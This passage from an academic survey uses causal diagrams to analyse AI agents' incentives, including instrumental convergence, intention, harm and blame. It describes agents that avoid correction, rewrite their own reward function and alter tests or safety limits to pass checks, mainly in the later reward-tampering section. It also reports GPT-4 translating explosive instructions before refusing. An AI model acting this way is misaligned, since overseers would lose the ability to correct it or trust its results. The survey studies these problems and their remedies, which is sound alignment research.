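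*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applies a wider body of economics and law to the same problem. A *complete contingent contract* would specify the agent's reward for every action in every possible state of the world. People hardly ever write one because they can't foresee every case, drafting takes time, and a court could not verify some of the facts that matter. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield find close parallels in reward design and conclude that mistakes in it are routine and largely unavoidable. They also note that, unlike a human agent, who already has a utility function, an AI system gets its goal from its designer, so in principle the system and the designer could share one. But once the stated reward differs from what the designer wants, each does better by its own measure through actions that may leave the other worse off, and the relationship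 becomes strategic.

Human contracts work despite their gaps because other institutions fill them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare a robot and a person who each receive a reward for every box they carry across a room. Neither agreement mentions a vase that later turns up in the way. The robot knocks it over, because its objective contains only what someone put into it and nobody included the vase. The person walks around it, because breaking it could mean paying for it, losing the job, or feeling ashamed. In terms of the five premises, law and custom give the person reasons that outweigh the gain from a shorter route, so premise 5 fails.

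One suggestion is that a company could reward its news feed for broader returns as well as clicks, such as whether users stay for years or what the press reports about the company. This is the counterpart of selling a firm to its manager. It would help where polarised users eventually leave. But the company's returns are not the same as users' welfare, and a broader reward also puts more variables on a path from the decision to utility. A recommender with press coverage in its reward would have an instrumental control incentive on press coverage, and might improve the company's coverage by recommending flattering articles.

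Everitt and colleagues distinguish their approach from mechanism design, the branch of economics that designs rules for agents. Mechanism design is difficult mainly because the agents know things the designer does not, while the difficulty for someone who builds the agent lies in the causal structure of the agent's surroundings.

### Incentives that come from the learning procedure

The argument so far assumes the system's objective is the one its designers wrote down. Krueger and colleagues showed in 2020 that the way a system learns can introduce an incentive its designers thought they had excluded. They studied *auto-induced distributional shift*, a change in an algorithm's data caused by the algorithm's own behaviour. A recommender can predict clicks better by learning more about its users, or by changing who its users are and what they like so that they are easier to predict. Many designers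 try to rule out the second method by scoring each prediction separately, so that later benefits don't count.

Krueger and colleagues built two "unit tests" to find out when this works. The first test is a prediction task with no inputs. The learner predicts two random numbers, each with an average of zero, and receives a penalty for squared error, so the best prediction for the current round is zero for both. The first number always has a variance of 1. The second normally has a variance of σ², but it will be exactly zero in the next round if the learner has just predicted more than 0.5 for the first number. Such a prediction adds at least 0.25 to the current round's expected error and removes σ² from the next round's. A learner that minimizes only the current round's error should never make it.

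In the second test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move, so its reward depends on both that move and its current one.

| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the current round's reward by 0.5 but lowers the next round's by 1. An agent that always cooperates averages 0, and one that always defects averages −0.5. The designers of this imagined system want an agent that ignores the future, so they count only the current reward, and the agent passes the test if it defects.

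Ordinary learning algorithms almost always passed both tests. Learners often failed, however, when Krueger and colleagues added *population-based training* with large populations and frequent replacement. This method runs many learners side by side, regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, and varies their settings. The loss and reward were unchanged, but the replacement step tends to copy cooperators. A learner that cooperated in the previous round earns 1 more in this round than one that defected, if both now take the same action. A cooperator that switches to defecting earns 0.5 once and −0.5 from then on.

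A further experiment helped separate the possible causes. It used a different outer algorithm, which adjusted the learner to maximise its total reward over one or more recent rounds. Cooperation appeared only when the total covered more than one round, which suggests that an outer process with a longer horizon is enough to restore the incentive. But population-based training had produced cooperation even with replacement after every round, so a longer horizon could not be the whole explanation.

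The other experiment used Q-learning, with no outer process and no weight on the future. If both previous moves were equally common, the agent would estimate the value of defecting at 0 and of cooperating at −0.5, and would defect. But an agent that usually repeats its last move mostly sees two cells of the table, −0.5 for defecting after defecting and 0 for cooperating after cooperating. Cooperation can then look as good as defection. In 10 of 30 runs the agent learned to cooperate most of the time, and the behaviour persisted in much longer runs. Krueger and colleagues had set the starting point by hand, giving the agent one artificial memory of a bad result from defecting and a first round that followed cooperation. Without such a start, the agent always learned to defect.

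They also tested a remedy called *context swapping*, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every round. A learner that cooperates then benefits whichever learner comes next, so it gains no advantage over its rivals. Context swapping brought cooperation close to the level seen with ordinary learning in both tests, although cooperation still reached up to 20% with ten learners and replacement after every round. Context swapping also prevented all the Q-learning failures.

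These are toy problems, and the policy in the second test has only one adjustable number. Krueger and colleagues deliberately built the incentive into both tests, so we can't infer from the results how common it is elsewhere. Population-based training is an unusually strong outer process because it copies the learners' parameters as well as their settings. The tests do show that a graph of the stated objective can lack a path that the full training process contains. The agent's move affects only the current reward in a graph of a single round, so premise 2 fails. When the graph includes the replacement step, the move also affects the next round's reward, which affects which learners survive.

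A company could produce the same effect without a special algorithm. Suppose its engineers train several recommenders to win only the next click, run each for a month, and keep the one with the most clicks over the whole month. If one version happens to polarise its users and so gets more clicks in the final weeks, the company will keep it. To work out what the system is optimised for, an analyst must therefore include every stage at which a person or program compares versions and keeps the best.

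### Do most goals lead to harmful means?

Each incentive so far has come from a particular objective. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom argue more broadly that a very capable agent would have reason to survive, keep its present goals, improve itself and acquire resources, whatever it ultimately wants, because these help with almost any goal. This claim is known as *instrumental convergence*. Bostrom adds that intelligence is compatible with any goal, and concludes that building a superintelligent machine would by default lead to an existential catastrophe. In terms of the five premises, the claim is that for most objectives some path runs through survival or resources, and that people lose when the agent secures them, as in the small example of the recommender with a stop button.

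Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, objects that this argument infers that something is rational to pursue from the fact that it would be useful to have. Being a billionaire would help most people with their aims, but few try to become one, because it would take a long time and they would probably fail. Saying that an agent "will be incentivised" to gain power can mean either that power would be useful to it or that it would be rational for it to pursue power. Distinguishing value of control from instrumental control incentives avoids part of this confusion.

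Gallow then tests the claim with decision theory. He represents an agent's desires as a function that assigns a number to every way the world could be, supposes these desires are drawn at random, and asks whether a rational agent with n options would choose a particular one with probability above 1/n. Some desires favour the opposite of what Bostrom expects. An agent that wants only to bring someone milk as soon as possible has no reason to hoard resources first, since that would delay the milk. Gallow proves that whenever two actions differ in their expected consequences, infinitely many possible desires favour each of them. This is compatible with instrumental convergence because instrumental convergence is a claim about what is likely, so he goes on to look for biases towards particular choices.

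Gallow finds that randomly chosen desires tend to favour actions that leave less to chance, actions that preserve the agent's desires, and actions that leave more choices open later. Chance matters because, if an agent can choose outcome A, outcome B or a coin toss between them, the coin toss is never worth more than the better outcome. Open choices matter because the agent's preferred outcome is more likely to be among them. If one door leads to a single outcome and another to a free choice among three, and the agent's desires rank the four outcomes at random, the best outcome is behind the second door three times out of four. Gallow finds no such bias towards survival, self-improvement, new technology or resources, and concludes that the results support Bostrom's prediction weakly at best.

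Even the bias towards preserving desires is disputed. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a paper in *Philosophical Studies*, argues that rationality does not require an agent to keep its goals, because an agent that abandons a goal does not thereby neglect the means to a goal it still has. This may be right about rationality, but it matters less for a system whose training scores total clicks over a year. Clicks still count towards the score if the system's aims change in June, so training will favour versions that keep earning clicks until December. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* raises the prior question of what it means to "promote" a goal. For an agent in a causal influence diagram, an action promotes the goal, by stipulation, if it raises expected utility.

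Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne add an objection to premise 5, that an agent might want power but not enough to destroy humanity for it. States seek power but do not usually wipe out every competitor, perhaps partly because they give some weight to the welfare of people elsewhere.

Gallow grants Bostrom the assumption that an agent's desires are random for the sake of argument, but notes that it is a doubtful model of a trained system, because training for a task makes some desires much more likely than others. Dropping the assumption does not settle whether staying switched on is useful to a trained system. A click-maximiser's objective is far from random, for example, and staying switched on helps to achieve it. A designer can learn little about a particular goal from whether most conceivable goals have this property, and the graph and the numbers for that goal are a better guide.

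### A fixed objective and a very capable agent

Marklund and colleagues replace random goals with a goal that carries some information about what the designer wants. Their agent knows its environment perfectly and maximises a *proxy reward* that its designers fixed in advance. The true reward, which the agent does not know, gives each outcome a value between −1 and 1. A policy chosen without knowing the environment or the true reward is useless but mostly harmless, like an untrained robot that falls over and lies there. A highly capable agent that pursues an arbitrary goal may rearrange the world in ways that have nothing to do with anyone's wishes. Marklund and colleagues call a result catastrophic if its value falls below a safety threshold V†, which lies between the values of these two cases.

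Their main theorem gives the least information that the proxy must contain about the true reward if the agent is to stay above the threshold:

I ≥ (1/p) × d(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2).

I is the information in bits. V̄ and σ̄ are the mean and standard deviation of the true reward when the agent optimises the best goal anyone could choose without information. The function d is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here measures how different two coins are, given their probabilities of landing heads. The number p is the highest average probability with which a capable agent could bring about any one outcome. If p is small, the designers can't just name one good outcome, because it will probably be unattainable, so they need to describe a long list of alternatives.

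Marklund and colleagues illustrate this with a coding agent that runs the software of an electricity grid. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them and alters the simulator to keep the tests passing. The designers could forbid these two tricks once they knew of them, but the theorem concerns how many others would remain. Marklund and colleagues estimate that describing one outcome might take terabytes and that a sufficient list might contain millions or billions of outcomes.

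That estimate depends on how rare good outcomes are. The bound measures the bits needed to single out some safe outcome, which can be far fewer than the bits needed to describe it in full. With a threshold of 0.5, a value of 0.01 for V̄ + σ̄/2, and a p of one in a billion, the divergence is about 2.3 bits and the bound is 2.3 billion bits, or roughly 290 megabytes, which designers could supply. The bound reaches the sizes in the grid example only if safe outcomes are so rare that singling one out takes nearly as much information as describing it in full. The bound is also only a minimum, so meeting it would not guarantee safety.

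The theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is good reveals nothing about any other. Human preferences are correlated, since someone who dislikes one blackout will probably dislike the next. A second theorem allows groups of outcomes that share the same reward, but it still treats the groups as independent of one another. Marklund and colleagues argue that the bound would stay large if each group were as hard to attain as its members. The theorem further assumes that what is good is independent of what is attainable, and that the designers never revise the objective. Marklund and colleagues suggest continual feedback as a way to avoid the problem. They also acknowledge that many current systems stop learning before release and do not explicitly optimise anything afterwards, which is in tension with their claim that the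 results apply to any objective from modern industrial development.

Both this theorem and Gallow's results concern agents that choose perfectly. Marklund and colleagues also study weaker optimisation, in which the agent trades the proxy reward against staying close to a harmless default policy, much as developers often keep a language model close to its original version during later training. They show that, however few bits the designers can supply, some combination of proxy and degree of optimisation does better than the default, provided that some of the default policies that look equally good are in fact better than others. So weakening premise 4 can make an imperfect objective useful.

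The result guarantees that a suitable proxy exists, but not that clicks are one. Suppose the recommender shows calm and provocative posts equally often by default, which is worth 0.95 to the principal. Any optimisation for clicks increases the share of provocative posts and lowers the principal's total towards 0.90, so keeping the recommender close to its default while it optimises for clicks only limits the loss.

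## Intended means, side effects and harm

The recommender's provocative posts lower users' welfare, although its designers do not want this and the recommender gains nothing from it. Describing this case requires distinguishing four concepts. An influence is a *means* if the agent gains utility through it, as the recommender gains clicks by polarising users' opinions. It is a *side effect* if the agent causes it but gains no utility through it, such as the fall in welfare. *Intention* concerns the agent's reasons for choosing its action. *Harm* concerns the people affected, who may be worse off whatever the agent's reasons were.

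*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the fire. Bob knew the car would burn, but he would still have lit the fire if the car was going to be destroyed anyway. He would not have lit it if the insurer was going to pay him anyway. He therefore intended to get the money but not to destroy the car.

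Lawyers call this *direct intent*. The wider notion of *indirect intent* also covers side effects that are almost certain, so someone who blows up a plane to collect the insurance on it indirectly intends the deaths of the people on board. The definitions below concern direct intent.

### Changing one number

Under a simple test, an agent intends to influence a variable if it would act differently were it unable to influence that variable. In the running example, suppose users' opinions stayed neutral whatever the recommender showed them. Provocative posts would then bring 0.35 clicks and calm posts 0.40. The recommender would switch to calm posts, so by this test it polarises its users intentionally.

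Now let provocative posts with a neutral opinion bring 0.42 clicks instead of 0.35.

| | Opinion neutral | Opinion polarised |
|---|---|---|
| Calm posts | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Provocative posts | 0.42 | 0.70 |

The recommender still has an instrumental control incentive on opinion, because its clicks would fall from 0.70 to 0.42 if its posts no longer polarised anyone. But it would show provocative posts even if opinion stayed neutral, since calm posts get only 0.40 clicks. By the simple test, it therefore no longer polarises users intentionally. This is an odd result, because 0.28 of the 0.30 clicks that provocative posts gain over calm ones depend on the change in opinion.

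The simple test gives the wrong answer whenever an agent has more than one reason to act. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, give the example of Louis, who wants Rufus and Sibella dead equally and plants a bomb at the table where they are going to have lunch. If the bomb could not affect Rufus, Louis would still plant it to kill Sibella, and if it could not affect Sibella, he would still plant it to kill Rufus. The test implies that he intends neither death.

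### Three definitions of intention

Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2015), in *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making*, wanted to model how people judge one another's intentions. They start from an influence diagram and its optimal policy σ*, and find the *best foreseen outcome*, the one with the highest product of utility and probability:

F = arg max over ζ of U(ζ) P(ζ | σ*).

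An intention I is then a smallest set of nodes, with the values they have in F, whose removal from the diagram changes the optimal policy:

σ*_∖I ≠ σ*.

They apply this to the trolley problem, in which someone can pull a switch to divert a runaway trolley from five people onto a side track where it will kill one man. If we remove the nodes for the man, pulling the switch is still the best policy, so his death is a side effect. In another version, the side track loops back towards the five, and the trolley stops only because it hits the man. Hitting him is then part of the intention, though killing him is not. People judge pulling the switch less permissible in the loop version.

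Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner fix variables instead of removing them. An agent that does a *intends to affect* the variables O if O belongs to some set O′ for which

E[u(a)] ≤ max over a′ in REF(a) of E[u(a′, O′ = o′_a)],

and no smaller part of O′ satisfies the same condition. Here o′_a stands for the values that O′ would take if the agent did a, and REF(a) is the set of alternative actions chosen for comparison. In words, if the agent could have these results for free, some other action would be at least as good. Louis would still plant the bomb if only one of the deaths was certain anyway, but he would have no reason to plant it if both were, so he intends both.

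An agent can intend to affect a variable without intending the value that results. A doctor who operates on a patient with lung cancer intends to affect whether the patient lives, but does not intend the patient's death, even if the operation causes it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore also require an intended value to be possible under the action and, on average, at least as good for the agent as any other possible value.

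Ward and colleagues found a fault in that addition. Suppose a recommender maximises watch time, and some users fall asleep with the app running. The recommender does best when this happens, although it cannot make anyone fall asleep. The 2018 definition implies that the recommender intends people to watch only when they are asleep.

Their own definition applies the test to particular *settings*, where a setting is one complete assignment of values to the background variables. An agent with policy π *intentionally causes* the outcome of O in setting e if O belongs to a set Y, each variable in Y has its own set of settings, with e among those for O, and some alternative policy π̂ satisfies

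E_π[U] ≤ E_π̂[U_{Y_π|W}].

W contains a set of settings for each variable in Y. The subscript means that each variable takes the value it would have under π in its own set of settings, and the value that follows from π̂ in all others. Neither Y nor any of these sets may be larger than necessary. This requirement excludes the case of the sleeping user, who would have "watched" under any policy.

### Where the definitions disagree

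The 2015 definition is the hardest to apply to the recommender. In the first trolley case, we can remove the man together with the utility that depends on him. Opinion, however, comes between posts and clicks, and the definition does not specify how to calculate clicks once opinion is removed. If we treat the missing opinion as neutral, the definition reduces to the simple test, and the recommender intends to polarise opinion in the running example but not in the variant. If we treat it as polarised, provocative posts score 0.70 against 0.45 in both versions, so the recommender does not intend to polarise anyone in either. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's restatement of the 2015 definition describes it as fixing the nodes, which favours treating opinion as polarised.

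Under their own definition, the recommender intends to affect clicks but not opinion. If we fix opinion as polarised, calm posts bring 0.45 clicks, which is less than 0.70, so this alone would not make the recommender switch to them. Fixing clicks alone makes calm posts just as good, so fixing opinion as well is superfluous. Neither 0.35 nor 0.42 enters this calculation, so the result is the same for the variant. In the running example, the result contradicts that of the simple test.

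Under Ward and colleagues' definition, the recommender intentionally causes only the clicks of users numbered 41 to 70, because users whose resistance number is 40 or lower would have clicked on calm posts too. Whether it also intends to polarise users depends on how one reads the requirement that nothing be larger than necessary. If a smaller set of variables may come with new settings, clicks alone suffice and the recommender does not intend to polarise anyone. If the settings may only shrink, it does intend to polarise users numbered 41 to 45, who would click even on calm posts if their opinions were polarised. If those five polarised opinions and the other 25 clicks were guaranteed whichever posts the recommender showed, calm posts would be as good as provocative ones, and neither guarantee would be enough alone.

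A small change to the graph has a larger effect than any of this. Suppose we keep the users and posts the same but replace the direct arrow from posts to clicks with a path through a new node, the attention that a post attracts. If we fix opinion and attention at the values that provocative posts produce, calm posts bring 0.70 clicks. Fixing opinion alone gives 0.45, and fixing attention alone gives 0.35 in the running example or 0.42 in the variant. Reaching 0.70 requires fixing both variables, so on Ward and colleagues' definition the recommender intends to affect both. It therefore intentionally polarises users numbered 41 to 70, under either reading.

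| Test | Running example (0.35) | Variant (0.42) |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental control incentive on opinion | Yes | Yes |
| Simple test | Intended | Not intended |
| Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, removed opinion treated as neutral | Intended | Not intended |
| Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, removed opinion treated as polarised | Not intended | Not intended |
| Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, three nodes | Not intended | Not intended |
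| Ward and colleagues, three nodes | Not intended, or only for users 41 to 45 | Same |
| Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, and Ward and colleagues, with attention added | Intended | Intended |

The bottom row seems the most sensible, because most of the recommender's gain depends on polarised opinions in both versions. But someone who wanted to clear the recommender could draw the graph with three nodes. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge that intention depends on the choice of variables. In the looping trolley case, for example, if one variable stands for both hitting the man and killing him, the person who pulls the switch intends his death.

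What an agent intends also depends on which alternatives we compare its choice with. In one of their examples, a philanthropist can pay for five schools and four clinics, or for two schools and five clinics, or do nothing. Each school or clinic is worth 1 to him, and either programme costs him 1 in overheads. He chooses the five schools and four clinics, for a total of 8. If we compare this with the other programme, he intends only the schools, because if the five schools were guaranteed, he would get 9 by switching. If we compare it with doing nothing, he intends both, since neither the schools nor the clinics alone would be worth 8. The same choice of comparison arises for a platform with thousands of possible posts.

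Two results do not depend on these choices. First, Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome of X only if a directed path leads from its decision through X to utility, which is also the test for an instrumental control incentive. No such path runs through welfare, so the recommender does not intend to lower it, whatever the numbers. Second, an intention is for a particular outcome, while a control incentive does not indicate which outcome the agent prefers. In the earlier version where provocative posts brought only 0.38 clicks, the recommender chose calm posts but still had a control incentive on opinion. None of these definitions implies that it chose calm posts to keep opinion neutral, even with attention in the graph, because it would get 0.45 clicks instead of 0.40 if it could combine the attention that calm posts attract with a polarised opinion.

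### Influence without a use for it

If a recommender hardens a person's opinions, that person may not care whether it did so as a means to gain utility or only as a side effect. In his thesis, Carey therefore adds *impact incentives* to the notions from 2021. They describe an agent's tendency to influence a variable in either case, so they capture the recommender's effect on welfare, which instrumental control incentives do not.

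The graph can rule out less when it comes to side effects. The agent cannot influence a variable if no directed path leads to it from the decision, but it may still influence a variable that has no path to utility. An analyst looking for side effects must therefore also draw parts of the world that don't affect the objective, and these are easy to leave out. The recommender's graph, for example, had no node for welfare until the principal's wishes came up.

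In *Counterfactual control incentives*, Armstrong and Gorman (2021) used the framework's own recommender diagram to criticise the control incentive. Researchers who call the concept one of their favourites agreed in reply that an agent may still influence a variable as a side effect, even without a control incentive on it.

Such influence can be systematic. In the earlier example, where anger rather than opinion brings clicks, suppose that half of all posts make users angry, and that 80% of these polarise opinion, compared with 20% of the others. A recommender that picks posts at random shows polarising posts half the time. One that maximises clicks picks only posts that make users angry, and if it chooses randomly among them, 80% of what it shows is polarising. It pushes opinion in one direction, though it gains nothing from the change, because the kind of post affects both opinion and clicks.

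If polarised users did click more, the recommender would also have a reason to choose the polarising posts among the angering ones, and the share would rise from 80% to 100%. To prevent this, a penalty for polarising posts would have to exceed the clicks that polarisation brings. When polarisation is only a side effect, the recommender loses no clicks by switching to angering posts that do not polarise, so even a tiny penalty would make it switch. Designs that remove the control incentive but leave the side effect in place need some penalty of this kind.

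### Harm as a comparison

The *counterfactual* account of harm compares what happened to someone with what would have happened, in the same circumstances, if the agent had acted differently. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) turns this account into a measure of harm on causal models. The measure does not depend on the agent's intentions, so it can count the recommender's side effects as harm.

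Because the comparison is made for each individual, it can reveal harm that an average hides. Suppose every user has welfare 0.6 with calm posts, while with provocative posts 80 users in 100 fall to 0 and the other 20 rise to 1. Average welfare is then 0.2, as before. The average loss of 0.4 combines losses of 0.48 and gains of 0.08, each averaged over all users. If instead 60 users rose to 1 and 40 fell to 0, average welfare would stay at 0.6, and a platform that tracked only the average would miss the harm to those 40 users.

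In one of Richens and colleagues' examples, a soldier is drowning and an officer decides not to swim out to him. A gunman then shoots the soldier. If the officer had swum out, that gunman would not have fired, but another would have, and the soldier would still have died. On Richens and colleagues' view, the officer therefore did no harm and only failed to help. A rival approach, based on theories of actual causation, lets the analyst hold fixed the fact that the second gunman did not fire. The soldier would then have survived if the officer had swum out, so this approach attributes harm to the officer.

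Philosophers have long objected that a simple comparison of outcomes treats every failure to benefit someone as harm. If Alice does not give Bob her golf clubs, he is worse off than if she had, but few people would say she harmed him. One can reply by comparing her action with a *default* action rather than with every action open to her. Alice's default is to keep her clubs, so she has not harmed Bob.

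This answers the objection but moves the dispute to the choice of default. Provocative posts harm the recommender's users if the default is calm posts, but not if the default is what most of the industry does and most of the industry shows provocative posts. The officer's case raises a similar difficulty. If any user who did not see provocative posts on one platform would have seen them on another, each platform could argue, by the same reasoning, that its users would have been polarised anyway.

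### Responsibility without intent

Harm that nobody intended can still be someone's fault. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner treat blame separately from intention, and measure how blameworthy an agent is for an outcome by comparing its action a with an alternative a′:

δ × (N − max(c(a′) − c(a), 0)) / N.

Here δ is how much more likely the outcome is under a than under a′, or zero if it is no more likely. The costs of the two actions are c(a) and c(a′), and N is a number larger than any of the costs. The larger N is, the less a costly alternative excuses the agent. The degree of blame is the highest value over all alternatives a′.

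Suppose the recommender's designers can either reward clicks, which is certain to polarise users, or choose an objective that costs 2 more and is certain not to. Then δ is 1 and, because the formula does not take their good intentions into account, their degree of blame for the polarisation is 0.8 if N = 10 and 0.5 if N = 4.

Ignorance does not necessarily excuse the designers either. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner allow the probabilities to be those the agent should have had. In their example, a doctor prescribes a drug he believes is safe, without reading the warning that it endangers patients with a heart condition. The relevant probability is the one he would have had after reading the warning. The same standard would apply to designers who never checked whether their posts changed anyone's opinions.

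One could calculate a degree of blame for the recommender itself, but the result would not show that software can deserve blame. The same caution applies to intention. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition starts from an agent's beliefs and preferences, and Ward and colleagues' main definition uses the causal model to represent the agent's beliefs. For systems whose beliefs nobody can inspect, Ward and colleagues add a *behavioural* definition, under which a system intends an outcome if it changes its policy once the outcome is guaranteed. They prove that the two definitions agree if the system acts optimally under every intervention and departs from its usual policy only for a strict gain.

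They acknowledge that the behavioural definition covers a very wide range of systems. A thermostat qualifies, for example, because it stops heating when something else keeps the room warm. Saying that a thermostat intends, in this sense, to warm the room describes what it would do under other conditions and leaves open whether it has mental states.

Ward and colleagues also tried the behavioural test on GPT-4, a language model from 2023. When a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, the model told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, the model recommended the aspirin. Its advice changed once help was already coming, so by this test it had intended to get the user medical help.

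Another case was less clear. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Taken literally, the test implies that the model had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. The model may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, in which case it did not intend to teach anyone to make it. Or it may have known all along, and the mention of C-4 led it to put avoiding harm ahead of being helpful, in which case it may have intended to teach the user. Both explanations fit the two replies, so an investigator would need other evidence to choose between them.

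## Tampering with rewards and feedback

In the examples so far, the agent's utility has been a given quantity, such as clicks. In a real system, a physical process produces the reward. Sensors or logs supply information, the *reward function* (usually a computer program) turns it into a number, and people may correct the program when they notice a mistake. An agent that can influence this process may get more reward without doing its task any better. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021; first released in 2019) uses causal influence diagrams to work out when an agent has an incentive to do this and which designs remove the incentive.

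### Tampering and gaming

Suppose a program rewards a self-driving car when its GPS receiver shows that it is at its destination. If the car changes the program so that every position counts as the destination, that is *reward function tampering*. If it exploits a bug in the receiver to appear to have arrived, that is *input tampering*, because the program works as written but gets false information. The car might also find that the program rewards every arrival, and drive in and out of the destination all day. This is *gaming* the reward function, because the car leaves the program and its information intact and exploits a mismatch between what the designers wrote and what they meant.

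Whether an influence counts as tampering depends on what the designers assumed. They expect the reward function to match their intentions, at least eventually, as long as certain conditions hold, for example that the agent doesn't edit the code or avoid correction. Everitt and colleagues define tampering with the reward function as making one of these conditions fail. Someone therefore has to specify which part of the environment is the reward function. In the running example, a user's opinion helps determine which posts earn clicks. A recommender that polarises its users is tampering with its reward if we count the opinion as part of the reward process, but gaming if we count it as part of the world in which the recommender does its task.

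### The path through the reward function

In the usual diagram of an agent that acts step by step, the environment has a state S_t at each time t, and the agent takes an action A_t and receives a reward R_t. To analyse tampering, Everitt and colleagues add a node Θ_t for the current settings of the reward function, so that the reward is R(S_t; Θ_t), and a node Θ* for the settings the user intends. The current settings can change between steps, either because the user corrects them or because the agent alters them.

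Along the path A₁ → S₂ → R₂, the agent does the task by changing the world, and the reward function scores the result. Along the path A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂, the agent changes the reward function itself. Because of this second path, the graph admits an instrumental control incentive on the reward function, but a model with this graph lacks the incentive if, for example, the function already gives every state the highest possible reward.

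Their main example is a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds and no rocks. At each step the agent receives

R_t = Θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + Θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area).

The initial settings are wrong because they reward rocks instead of diamonds. If the agent walks over the user's tile, the user corrects the settings to +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. The grid also has one tile for each setting, and stepping on it switches that setting between −1 and +1. Suppose the grid has one diamond and two rocks, and the goal area has room for all three. The reward per step is then as follows.

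| Settings of the reward function | Diamond only | Rocks only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial: diamonds −1, rocks +1 | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| Intended: diamonds +1, rocks −1 | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| Both +1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

A standard agent that maximises the reward it receives walks around the user, steps on the diamond tile and gathers everything, for a reward of 3 per step. Under the intended settings this is worth −1, less than an empty goal area. Gathering only the rocks, as the initial settings encourage, would be worth −2. The user loses mainly because the agent avoids correction, since a corrected agent would have gathered only the diamond, which is worth 1.

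Denison and colleagues found in 2024 that language models trained on a series of increasingly exploitable tasks sometimes rewrote their own reward function, in under 1% of cases. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) calls this result striking but links it to an artificial course of training.

Everitt and colleagues compare several remedies in the grid.

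| Agent | Does it accept correction? | What it gathers |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | No, and it changes a setting itself | Diamond and rocks |
| Judges the future by its present reward function and foresees its own change of goal | No | Rocks |
| Judges the future by its present reward function and ignores its own change of goal | Yes | Diamond |
| Learns the intended reward directly | Yes, as soon as possible | Diamond |
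| Uses the reward function that a safe policy would have led to | It predicts the correction | Diamond |

### Judging the future by the present reward function

Jürgen Schmidhuber encountered this problem in 2007 while designing programs that could rewrite any part of their own code, including their goals. His solution was to let the agent judge future states by its current reward function. Under this approach, called *current-reward optimisation*, the agent at time k maximises the sum of R(S_t; Θ_k) over future times t, instead of the sum of R(S_t; Θ_t). In the grid, switching the diamond setting no longer helps the agent, because it still judges the result by the initial settings, which give 1 for all three objects and 2 for the rocks alone.

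But the agent's later actions will follow whatever settings it has by then. It might spend several steps pushing rocks into the goal area, meet the user, and then push the rocks out again to make room for the diamond. An agent can plan for such reversals or ignore them.

If the agent plans for changes to its reward settings, it has a reason to prevent them. Passing the user would lead it to gather the diamond later, which is worth −1 by its present settings, while avoiding the user leads to a reward of 2. It leaves all the settings alone, walks around the user and gathers rocks. In the diagram, the incentive follows the path A₁ → Θ₂ → A₂ → S₃ → R₃, where the initial function determines R₃. This is Omohundro's argument that agents will preserve their goals, applied to a mistaken goal.

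If an agent ignores the fact that its goal will change, it plans as if it would choose every later action under its present settings. It therefore values a plan the same whether or not the route passes the user. There is a wall on one side of the agent and the user is directly below, so the shortest route to the rocks crosses the user's tile. The agent takes that route, receives the correction and gathers the diamond. This result depends partly on the layout, because if the user stood in a far corner, the agent would have no reason to detour and would keep gathering rocks.

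Which agent is better depends on whether protecting the reward function from accidents matters more than letting the user change it. The choice of learning algorithm may determine by default which kind of agent results. Everitt and colleagues expect some variants of Sarsa to plan for a change of goal and Q-learning to ignore it, much as the two differ in how they treat overridden actions.

Their results for these agents rest on three assumptions about the reward function, each of which corresponds to a missing arrow in the diagram:

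- It is *private*, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. This fails if others can inspect it, because the agent may then change it to convince them that it will cooperate.
- It is *uninformative* about how the state will change. This fails if the user's reaction to an altered reward function would reveal something useful about the environment. An agent that plans for its change of goal might then alter the function to see what the user does. An agent that ignores the change plans as if it will never see later settings, so it does not need this assumption.
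- It is *state-based*, meaning that it scores states of the world and not the later settings of the reward function. Suppose designers want to encourage the agent to accept correction, and add a bonus for every step at which the diamond setting is +1. The agent can collect the bonus by stepping on the diamond tile itself, without going near the user.

Privacy can easily fail, as the running example shows. If we treat the user's opinion as a setting of the reward function, a recommender that judges posts by the user's present, neutral opinion shows calm posts. But people act on their opinions, so if polarised users drew their friends into arguments on the platform, the recommender could gain from polarising users even while judging posts by their present opinion. Path-specific objectives, the subject of the next section, extend the idea of judging by present opinion to any causal path a designer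 wants to exclude.

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) reports that for years nobody had tested current-reward optimisation in ordinary learning systems. The paper's method checks new experiences before the agent learns from them. When an observed reward differs from what the agent's reward model predicts, the method briefly trains two copies of the agent, one with the new experience and one without. It then scores both copies by the agent's current estimate of reward, and discards the experience if including it lowers the score.

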